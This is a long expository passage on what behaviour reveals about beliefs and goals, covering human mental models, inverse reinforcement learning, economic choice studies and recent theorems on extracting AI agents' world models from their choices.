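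They label this part of the argument a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. Showing that a sensible explanation is complicated does not show that anything simpler would generate the same behaviour. If people really do have goals and plan how to reach them, the shortest program that generates their behaviour may be one that describes the goals and the planning. The absurd explanations, which have to be built from that program, would then be slightly longer. The argument might also extend to cases where its conclusion seems wrong. In physics, one could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

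Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any explanation of a person's behaviour fits equally well if the person's goals are reversed and the planner aims for the worst outcome instead of the best. For example, a man who likes warmth and usually gets it could instead be described as hating warmth and being just as reliably bad at avoiding it. Written as programs, the two explanations differ by a couple of minus signs. That difference is too small for simplicity to decide between them, and which program is shorter could depend on the programming language.

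The choice between the two accounts doesn't matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, notes that we can use either of two theories if they always make the same predictions. But someone who wanted to help the man would turn his heating up if one account were true and off if the other were.

Nobody would take the second account of this man seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Asking the man whether he likes being warm does not solve the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and a planner that aims for the worst outcome would make him say the opposite of what he wants. We have to assume that he is trying to tell the truth. That is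 usually safe, so the theorem is no reason to give up on recovering mental models, but it means every reconstruction rests on some assumption that behaviour cannot confirm.

### When people plan ahead

Ambiguity remains even if we know how people plan. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in computer science, that try to infer what people want from a series of decisions. Both usually assume that people plan ahead and choose by a softmax rule, much as Reddy and colleagues assumed of Lunar Lander players.

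Beliefs and goals are hard to recover from behaviour because describing them takes many more numbers than describing the behaviour. In a task with ten situations and two actions, ten numbers fully describe someone's behaviour, each giving the probability of taking the first action in one situation. An explanation of that behaviour contains 201 numbers: 20 rewards, 180 probabilities describing what the person expects to follow from each action, and one number for how much they discount later rewards.

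Any observed behaviour can be explained by assigning each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A person with these rewards would behave exactly as observed, because the formula just redescribes how often they take each action as how much they like it.

Suppose we know the person's expectations *T* and the discount factor *γ*, which leaves only the 20 rewards. They are still not identifiable. Rawat and Rust explain that for any reward *R*, all rewards of the following form produce the same behaviour:

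*R*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*), summing over next situations *s′*

Here *h* assigns any number to each situation. That number is added when the person expects to arrive in the situation and subtracted when they leave it, so the sums cancel over any sequence of actions.

For example, a woman lights her stove on 88% of cold evenings. Perhaps lighting it takes her 1 unit of effort and she values the warm room at 3, which gives log-odds of 3 − 1 = 2 (ignoring the discount). Or perhaps she doesn't care about warmth but enjoys lighting fires, which she values at 2. Setting *h* in the formula to 3 for the warm room and 0 for every other situation gives this second account. The table shows what each account predicts if her wood is damp, so that the stove warms the room only half the time, and if somebody pays her 1 unit for lighting it.

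| What she values | Dry wood | Damp wood | Dry wood, paid to light it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (3), less effort (1) | 88% | 62% | 95% |
| Lighting fires (2) | 88% | 88% | 95% |

Both accounts predict the same response to a payment, though they differ about damp wood. Someone who only wants to know how she would respond to a payment can therefore use either account. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that many such predictions are safe even when the reward is not identifiable. For the same reason, offering her a payment would not help an observer find out what she wants.

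*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same result and adds that no amount of data removes the ambiguity. It also states that the reward can be identified up to a constant if people care only about the situation they are in, not what they do, and the actions' effects differ in the right ways. Assuming that people care only about their situation would exclude the enjoyment of lighting fires, but also the effort of lighting them and the guilt of wasting fuel.

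### Pictures, lists and response times

John Anderson, whose theory of production rules underlies the Cognitive Tutors, argued in 1978 that behaviour also doesn't reveal the form in which people hold information. Psychologists were then debating whether people imagine an object using something like a picture or something more like a list of statements.

The best-known evidence came from a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. People saw two drawings and had to say whether they showed the same object from different angles. The more the angles differed, the longer people took, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at about 60 degrees per second.

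A theory without pictures can predict the same times. Suppose people store an object as a list of coordinates and rotate it by recalculating them one degree at a time. Larger angles would then take longer. If people instead calculated the rotated coordinates in one step, every angle would take equally long, which contradicts the data. Anderson gave a general method for constructing such rival theories. In the rival theory, the mind converts its representation into the one the original theory proposes, applies the original process, and converts the result back. This works whenever each representation can be converted into the other without losing information. An experiment can therefore test a representation only in combination with a process.

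Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that this understates how hard mimicry is. The translations also take time and effort, so a rival theory that predicts the same answers may not predict the same response times, or the same slowdown as the problem gets harder. Response times do exclude many theories, so this is a good reply to carelessly built rivals, but they don't clearly favour pictures here. The list theory has to assume that people recalculate in small steps, but the picture theory also has to assume that they turn the picture gradually, because nothing about a mental picture prevents it from jumping to a new angle.

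Anderson thought that only decisive physiological data could settle the question. In 1999, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain area that handles the early stages of vision. People became slower at comparing patterns of stripes that they had memorised and were now imagining. This suggests that imagining uses part of the brain's visual system. Sceptics such as Pylyshyn answered that a brain area can take part in imagining without storing anything like a picture.

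Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out when brain data can help in general. They can distinguish two models that predict the same choices if the models predict different brain signals for those choices. For instance, dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected rewards and hardly at all to expected ones, so their activity carries information about an animal's expectations that its choices may not. But the researcher has to know how the signal relates to the quantity in the model. If we know only that the signal rises with the quantity, it can show which of two rewards was more surprising but not by how much. The researcher has then replaced the assumption about planning with one about the brain, which is an improvement only if somebody has tested the new assumption separately.

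### Assuming that people's beliefs are correct

Economists often avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the transition model from records of what happened, and needs to infer only the rewards. The assumption may be reasonable for someone who has done the same job for years and sees the results every day.

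Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate is of little use for recovering mental models, because it rules out the false beliefs that researchers are looking for. Such beliefs seem to be common. In all four studies that Rouse and Morris mention, including Jagacinski and Miller's study of switching points, the inferred models differed systematically from the real system.

Even if we assume that a person's beliefs are correct, we can't identify their rewards from behaviour alone, as the woman with the stove shows. Rawat and Rust describe two common extra assumptions. One is that the reward for one action in each situation is known. In the stove example, we might set the reward for doing nothing in a cold room to 0 and for sitting in a warm room to 3, then work out the negative reward for lighting the stove from her behaviour. If the assumed values are wrong, the model will still fit her behaviour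 perfectly but may mispredict what she does with damp wood.

The alternative is to watch the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. A 2021 theorem by Haoyang Cao and colleagues shows that this can identify rewards up to a constant. In the stove example, the researcher could watch the woman with dry wood and then with damp wood, but this works only if she knows that the wood is damp. If she doesn't, she will still light it 88% of the time, and the researcher will conclude that she enjoys lighting fires.

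### Tennis players who want to win

A researcher who already knows what people want can focus on what they believe. Professional tennis is a promising case, because we can be fairly sure the players want to win and are trying hard. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) set the value of winning a service game at 1 and losing it at 0, and tried to infer servers' beliefs from where they serve.

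A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If both players choose perfectly, the server should be equally likely to win the game whichever direction they pick, since otherwise they could do better by using the best one more often. Economists tested this using records compiled by tennis fans, typically covering 100 to 200 service games for each pair of players. They estimated how often each kind of serve landed in and how often the server then won the point. For most of the leading players, the chances of winning differed between directions.

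The economists then calculated the best choice of serve direction at every score. Switching to it would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a player who wins 55% of points will win about 62% of games. The calculation assumes that the receiver doesn't notice the change and adapt, so they don't recommend the strategy.

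To find out why servers fall short, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues looked for beliefs that would make the recorded serves sensible. Knowing that players want to win was not enough, because the beliefs that fit the serves also depend on how far ahead players plan. The economists tried three versions, in which the server tries to win the whole game, the current point, or just the current serve. The single-serve version usually failed because it couldn't explain why players aim their first and second serves differently. The whole-game version nearly always failed because it implied that servers were too pessimistic about their chances. The single-point version fitted best in most cases, and given the beliefs it implied, the servers' choices were close to the best available. The economists conclude that the players choose well but have wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

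The economists may be right, but their argument is not secure. They judge a planner by whether it implies that the players are too pessimistic. That test assumes the players' beliefs are fairly close to the truth, yet the study concludes that those beliefs are wrong. Servers may also have goals beyond winning the current game. A server who sometimes serves in a weaker direction to stay unpredictable for the rest of the match would look like someone with a false belief about that serve. The underlying finding is also in dispute. Earlier studies that the economists cite, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, found that servers do about equally well in each direction.

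Even so, tennis is one of the better cases for inferring beliefs, because few activities have such clear goals. The theorems about AI agents in the next section similarly assume that the agent is good at reaching the goals it is given.

### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can also ask people what they believe and analyse the answers together with their choices. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player earned 25 points a round if both defected and between 32 and 48 if both cooperated. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another.

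Before each game, the players chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting, or cooperating until the other player defects. Two people might choose always to defect for different reasons. One may be what economists call a level-1 player, who thinks the others pick their strategies at random. Another may be a level-2 player, who has worked out that level-1 players will defect, and that defecting against them earns 25 points a round while cooperating earns 12. A third may simply be confused or copying someone. Their choices are identical, so the researchers also asked the players how likely they thought each strategy was among the others, and paid them more for accurate answers.

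Gill and Rosokha studied 394 students and classified a substantial fraction as level-1 or level-2. Players who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be level-2, and players were more likely to be level-2 in the last of the 25 games than in the first.

The classification depends on the tolerance, meaning how far a player's beliefs and choices can depart from a type and still count as a match. Hardly anyone qualifies under a very strict tolerance, while under a loose one many players fit both types and some confused players fit one by accident. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that put the most people into exactly one type, then checked that their results held for other tolerances. This is a sensible way to sort people, but it makes the types look as common and distinct as possible with these data. The fraction of players assigned to each type is therefore not a neutral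 measure of how many people reason that way.

Asking people for their strategies and beliefs also has drawbacks. Choosing a whole strategy in advance may lead people to plan more than they would if they decided round by round, although Gill and Rosokha cite evidence that people use a similar mix of strategies either way. Players may also make up the beliefs they report to justify a choice they have already made. Paying them for accuracy discourages this but doesn't guarantee that the reported belief guided the choice.

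### Designing the disturbance

If no assumption about goals or beliefs seems safe, researchers can change the task and observe how people respond. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes making this the basis of psychological measurement. Engineers identify an unknown machine by feeding it chosen inputs and recording its outputs. Cipresso would do the same with people, for instance by changing the rules of a task or increasing the time pressure in virtual reality. A model passes if it behaves as the person does under disturbances not used to build it.

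Passing such a test is good evidence, but the kind of disturbance matters more than how many there are. Paying the woman to light her stove would be useless no matter how often it was repeated, while one week of visibly damp wood might be enough.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about people who misjudge how well things turn out. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown probability of giving a good result rather than a bad one. The user learns from experience and tends to choose the options that seem better. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

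Suppose the user recognises only 90% of good results as good and mistakes 30% of bad results for good ones. To this user, an option that succeeds 80% of the time will seem to succeed 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time will seem to succeed 60% of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 78% and 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues show that such a counterpart always exists, so somebody who sees only the choices can do no better than guess whether the user is biased. The result depends on the observer not knowing the real success rates, which are 80% and 50% in this example.

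Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, where people who are confident in an option explain away its failures. An observer can detect this bias by keeping the user on one option and making it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will then abandon the option, while one with a strong enough bias will stick with it because they saw most of the failures as successes. The researchers calculate how many failures are enough for a given level of certainty. Their proof requires the user to be very confident in the option beforehand, and nobody has yet shown whether an observer could detect the bias without intervening.

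The same intervention can fail to reveal a different bias. If a user overlooks some good results but always recognises bad ones, they will see a run of failures as anyone else would. A run of successes might work better, since the biased user would miss some of them. So researchers need to know roughly what kind of bias they are looking for before they can design a test for it. They would also have to rule out other reasons for carrying on, such as a belief that the failures are temporary, which would be true in this experiment.

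### Limits on the researcher's side

Whatever method researchers use, they can never list every candidate mental model because, as Rouse and Morris pointed out, a model can be wrong in endlessly many ways.

Researchers also have to describe other people's mental models in terms of their own. Kempton sorted his informants' remarks into two theories of the thermostat that he could state clearly. An informant whose idea of heating fitted neither theory might have seemed confused, or seemed to hold only part of one. A second researcher who starts from a different description of the system can reveal some of the first researcher's assumptions, but not the ones they share.

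Finally, measuring a model may change it, as Kempton's questions did with Bill. Rouse and Morris conjecture that mental models may have an uncertainty principle like the one in physics. Physicists can derive their principle and calculate the minimum uncertainty, whereas the effect of questioning somebody varies with the method. Hourly records from a thermostat probably change nothing, but an interview may change a good deal. Researchers can estimate an interview's effect by interviewing only half of the participants and comparing how both halves behave afterwards.

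### When a mistake looks like a preference

Product and policy designers rarely try to identify people's beliefs. They usually assume that people know what they are doing and treat their behaviour as evidence of what people want.

Suppose an energy company assumes that everyone knows a higher setting doesn't heat a house faster. In the thermostat example, this sets *p* to 0 and makes the log-odds −*kc*. If a man turns his dial to maximum on half of all cold evenings, the company concludes that *c* is 0, meaning he doesn't mind waste. If he does it on 86% of evenings, the company estimates *c* at −1.8, and he appears to enjoy waste. A campaign against waste, the obvious response, wouldn't help if he already dislikes waste strongly and is only mistaken about how his thermostat works.

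A leaflet explaining how thermostats work would suit him much better. If it reduced his *p* from 0.9 to 0, his log-odds would fall to −9 and he would almost never use the maximum setting. The doubter with *c* = 1 would still use it on 27% of evenings after reading the same leaflet. The company's records of the two men would have looked the same until the leaflet arrived.

Treating behaviour as preference can still work well where most people's beliefs are roughly right. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google researchers built from 110 million Google Maps trips. It learned how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. But a method like this cannot distinguish drivers who dislike a road from drivers who wrongly think it is always jammed. If enough drivers made that mistake, the system would steer everybody else away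 from a good road.

The mistake can also keep itself going. Biechy and colleagues prove that a user with a strong enough confirmation bias has some chance of choosing a worse option forever while growing more certain of that choice. An unbiased user would eventually find the better one. Software that learns from choices would record the option the biased user picks every day as a firm favourite. If it then stopped offering the alternatives, the user could no longer discover that one of them was better.

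## What an AI agent's behaviour proves about its model of the world

People bring their own goals to a task, and researchers have to guess them. This makes human behaviour ambiguous, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same actions. With an AI agent, a researcher can remove this source of ambiguity by setting the goal and counting how often the agent achieves it. Since 2024, several groups have proved theorems about how much of an agent's world model can be inferred from its behaviour under these conditions.

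The best-known result is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The paper also gives a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and most inverse planning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. This procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal.

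### Offering an agent a choice of goals

The theorem covers environments with a limited number of situations, in which the agent always knows which situation it is in, can get from any situation to any other, and takes actions whose effects never change. A goal is a chain of sub-goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

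The agent must also be competent. On every goal up to depth *n*, it must succeed at least (1 − *δ*) times as often as the best possible agent, where *δ* is its failure rate relative to that agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent, or whether it plans.

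Suppose a robot's gripper holds a part on 30% of attempts, and an observer wants to infer this figure from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot the goal of either pressing a red button and then succeeding on at most three of ten grip attempts, or pressing a green button and then succeeding on more than three. The buttons only commit the robot to one of these results. It has to make ten attempts either way and cannot influence how they turn out, so its best choice is the button for the more likely result. The observer then repeats the test with other numbers in place of three.

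| Number in the goal | Chance of at most that many successes | Chance of more | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible robot switches from green to red at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3. The observer only needs to see which button the robot presses first under each goal and doesn't have to watch the grips.

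A robot that acted as if its grip held half the time would switch at 5. When the number in the goal was 3, it would press green and succeed 35% of the time, just over half as often as the best robot, which would succeed 65% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 therefore cannot make this mistake. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

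Longer goals narrow the range. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, getting into position to act and then obtaining the required result, and the button adds one more to the total. Five attempts therefore make a goal of depth 11, and 50 attempts make one of depth 101. With *P* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/9), or about 0.22, at depth 11 and at most √(0.42/90), or about 0.07, at depth 101.

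According to the formula, even a poor agent must have learned a lot if its goals are long enough. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (*δ* = 0.9) has the same bound of 0.07 at depth 901. The bound is less informative for rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard, so an observer would need much longer goals to find out whether it expects rare accidents.

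*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the questions can also be simpler. Suppose the robot can bet either that its next attempt will succeed or that its next three will all fail. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of three failures is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the best robot bets on the failures. With four failures, the chance falls to 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and it bets on the success. Only a success probability between about 0.28 and 0.32 fits both answers. Richens and colleagues used similar questions in their experiment.

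### What it means to contain a world model

Under these assumptions, the environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's policy. This is the sense in which agents "contain" world models in the paper's title. Similarly, an astronomer could calculate the tilt of the Earth's axis from a table of sunset times for every latitude and date, although the tilt appears nowhere in the table. The theorem is about what information the policy contains, not how the system represents it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test the trained network itself.

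This is still more than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby established with their influential 1970 theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But a controller that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy the theorem, and nobody could predict anything from such a "model".

An agent that succeeds nearly as often as possible cannot have many false beliefs that matter, so studying false beliefs requires a different version of the new theorem. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure works if the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own world model. Under that assumption, the robot that switches at 5 has a world model in which the grip holds half the time, whatever the real rate is. This is much closer to recovering a mental model, but the assumption is harder to check, because an observer can measure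 how often an agent succeeds in the real environment but not how often it would succeed in the environment its world model describes.

### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a small simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, then planned using what they had learned. The extraction program saw only the agents' choices. The table shows the average error in the extracted probabilities.

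| Steps of experience | Goals with a maximum depth of 10 | Goals with a maximum depth of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals hardly improved the world models extracted from the least experienced agents, presumably because the program was already extracting those agents' models fairly accurately and the models themselves were wrong.

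Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The error still shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts, apparently because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents will probably also fail completely at some things.

The size of the errors is less impressive. The researchers say they averaged the errors over every combination of situation, action and next situation. The probabilities of the 20 possible next situations must add up to 1, so their average is 0.05, and a program that guessed 0 every time would have an average error of 0.05. The extraction did better than that only for the more experienced agents. The researchers also built these agents with an explicit world model, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract an existing model, not whether an agent built without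 one will acquire one.

### Why short-sighted agents reveal so little

A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents that achieve single-step goals perfectly but may be very bad at longer ones. For single-step goals, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. A robot with two grippers will use the left one whether the left and right grippers hold a part 90% and 80% of the time or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that such choices put no limit on any single transition probability. In the extreme case, every action has the same effect, so any choice is perfect and the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

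The choices do show that the chosen gripper is at least as good as the other. An observer could learn more by offering a bet with known odds, like the lottery ticket in the thermostat example. If the robot prefers its left gripper to a 50% chance of success but not to a 60% chance, it acts as if the gripper's chance of success is between 50% and 60%. The theorem's one-step goals don't include such bets, but its longer goals make up for this by letting the agent bet on how often something will happen.

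### Agents that act at random

The original theorem applies only to agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Many AI agents choose partly at random, which can hide what they know. Given one of the either-or goals, an agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices reveal nothing about its model of the world.

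Cifuentes proves that a version of the theorem still holds for random policies if the failure rate is below one half, but with a looser bound. For *P* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent's average failure rate be low, which better describes the agents in the experiment. The observer adds up the probabilities of pressing the green button instead of looking for a single switching point. In the gripper example, the best robot always presses green for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so its probabilities add up to 3. A less decisive robot might press it with probabilities of 0.97, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03 for the numbers 0 to 5, which also add up to 3. After a small correction, the total divided by the number of attempts gives the estimate.

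Relaxing the assumption in this way weakens the result. In the original theorem, long enough goals make the error bound small for any failure rate below 1. In Nayebi's version, the bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate, because an agent that does well on average may have no information about a few of the transitions.

### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes also shows that the bound for random policies still holds when the agent has only imperfect evidence of its situation. It holds even for a robot that can see nothing, because the goals still refer to the real situations. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually get into position and attempt the grip, and it can complete the goal without detecting that it has. Only the first move, the bet, requires judgement, and to bet well the robot must have learned how often the grip holds.

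Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know about anything it can't observe. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

Nayebi shows that a low failure rate does not determine the transition probabilities when the agent can't see its situation. This seems to contradict the previous result, but Nayebi's goals are about future observations, and different hidden workings can produce the same observations. Nayebi also proves that an agent with a low failure rate must have a memory that distinguishes between past experiences that call for clearly different predictions.

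All these agents also know their goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that is not told which task it faces and can rely only on its own experience. Any information it has about the world must then be in its memory, and an observer can't extract that information just by changing the instructions. People are often in this position when they start using an unfamiliar device.

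### Competence in only some places

No realistic agent is good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable for agents that respond only to the current situation and goal and ignore what happened earlier. Unless such an agent is perfect, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit once the goals are long enough.

Small weaknesses accumulate over a long goal. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best one to get through some step, a goal that repeats the step 500 times reduces its success rate to under 1% of the best agent's (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). This makes the claim about poor agents with very long goals less impressive, because hardly any agent could keep to a fixed failure rate on every goal of that length. However, the extraction procedure only needs the agent to be good at the either-or goals about the transition in question.

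Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1, for every *r*. They certify the transition if the agent's choices fit the true probability closely enough, and then estimate that probability from the point where the agent switches. With 100 attempts, *P* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.03. Most of this error comes from the failure rate, so more attempts would not remove it.

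The certification step uses the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so an observer can confirm that an agent has learned something the observer already knows, but can't learn anything new about the environment this way. The step still helps observers decide where to trust an agent. In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent consistently found the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often went round in circles.

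An agent's behaviour reveals much less about its world model when the agent does badly. Lu and colleagues prove that, if an agent fails too often at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. An observer who assumed the agent was competent would then attribute that false model to it, but the agent might have an accurate model and be bad at planning, as might the player in the maze who wasted a key. Lu and colleagues draw no conclusions about what the agent has learned at transitions that fail the check.

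### Two models that recommend opposite treatments

Even a perfect record of what an agent expects from its actions may not be enough to predict what it would do if the environment changed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who watches an agent pursue one known goal in one environment and must then predict its choices in another.

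They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its world model, and that the agent is grounded. An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct. Assuming groundedness might be reasonable if the agent learned by trial and error in that environment.

The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can be at either of two levels. The system is grounded, so it has accurate information on how often each treatment works and how often patients have each level of blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one of the two levels. The question is which treatment the system will recommend for these patients.

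Two fifths of patients have that blood pressure anyway, so the system has data on how they respond. For the other three fifths, it has data only on what happens at the other level. The table shows two world models that fit all the system's data.

| | Model 1, treatment A | Model 1, treatment B | Model 2, treatment A | Model 2, treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients already at that blood pressure | 1 in 2 recover | 2 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 2 |
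| Patients whose blood pressure the drug would change | 0 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 3 in 3 | 0 in 3 |
| Everyone, with blood pressure fixed | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Without the second drug, both models predict that 40% of patients will recover on treatment A and 60% on treatment B. A system with either model would recommend B, so its recommendations could not show which model it has. Once the second drug fixes everybody's blood pressure, a system with the first model would still recommend B, but one with the second would switch to A.

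### When an observer can still rule something out

The observer can sometimes still set limits on what the system believes. In this example, out of every five patients, those the system has seen at the right blood pressure contribute two recoveries with B and one with A, which gives B a lead of 0.2. The other three fifths of patients could raise or lower that lead by up to 0.6, so the system may believe anything from a lead of 0.8 for B to a lead of 0.4 for A.

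Now suppose that 80% of patients already had that blood pressure, and that 70% of them recovered with B and 30% with A. These patients would contribute 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to B's overall lead, and the remaining patients could change that lead by at most 0.2. Every model that fitted the data would therefore favour B, so the observer could be sure the system would not recommend A. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way. An observer can usually rule out more decisions when a change makes an already common situation universal than when it creates one the agent has rarely met.

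Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not how, we cannot rule out any decision, because its world model could represent the change in many ways.

Weaker assumptions also leave more possibilities open. In the original example, A's lead could be as large as 0.4. If the system's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the maximum rises to about 0.55. The system may also have learned its own version of the goal, such as a measure of health that usually but not always agrees with the hospital's. If at least 90% of the patients who recover by the hospital's measure also count as healthy by the system's, A's lead could be up to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the lead could be anything up to 1, and the observer can't use the system's past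 behaviour to predict what it will recommend.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can show that an agent believes its decisions are fair. They call a decision fair if the person would have done equally well as a member of a different group, such as another sex or race. Suppose an agent approves loans, and 70% of the loans to one group work out well. Nobody sees how the same applicants would have done as members of another group. The agent could believe that their success rate would have been anywhere from 70 percentage points lower to 30 points higher, and still make the same decisions. Because this range always includes zero, an observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is being unfair. Nor can the observer conclude that it believes it is being nearly fair, since the range is always 100 points wide.

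Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm. By the researchers' definition, a treatment harms a patient who would have been better off with the alternative. In the medical example without the second drug, A works for 40% of patients and B fails for 40%. B could harm anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients, depending on how much these two groups overlap. But if A worked for 90% and B for only 30%, B would have to harm at least 60%. According to the paper's introduction, an agent's perception of harm "can provably not be inferred" from its behaviour. This is too strong, because the paper's own theorem limits what the agent can believe.

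Nayebi proves that the extraction procedure has a corresponding limit, because even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Longer goals wouldn't help, because no goal can require a patient to receive only treatment A and only treatment B at the same time.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

The extraction procedure recovers the probability of each result of each action in the environment as it stands. A grounded agent already knows these probabilities, and the two medical models assign them identical values. Bellot and colleagues therefore take roughly what Richens and colleagues recover as given, and ask what an observer who knows these probabilities still cannot predict. If giving the second drug were one of the system's own actions, its effects would be among the transition probabilities, and an observer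 could find out what effects the system expects by giving it the right either-or goals.

The observer could also change the patients' blood pressure and see what the system recommends. An earlier theorem, published by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, shows how much such interventions can reveal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with another choice between two treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only on patients with some hidden condition, and treatment B only on those without it. The observer sets the share of patients with the condition and tells the agent what it is each time. If the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches 40%, it must consider the treatments equally good at that point. So 0.4 times A's success rate equals 0.6 times B's, and the agent must be acting as if A is 1.5 times as effective as B on the patients each one suits.

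By repeating this with many interventions, including some that hide information from the agent, the observer can reconstruct which things affect which, at least among those that matter for the agent's goal. If the agent always responds perfectly, the reconstruction is exact in almost all cases. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that affect the outcome. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions.

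Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose an agent only ever observes a damp room and a misted window together. It can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone wipes the window and it has to judge whether the room is now dry.

| What the observer can do | What a competent agent's choices then determine |
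|---|---|
| Watch it pursue one goal in one environment | Limits on what it will do after a change, sometimes too wide to be useful |
| Set it many goals in one environment | How likely each result of each action is |
| Change the environment and tell it what has changed | Which of the things that matter to its goal affect which others |

### Using the same questions with people

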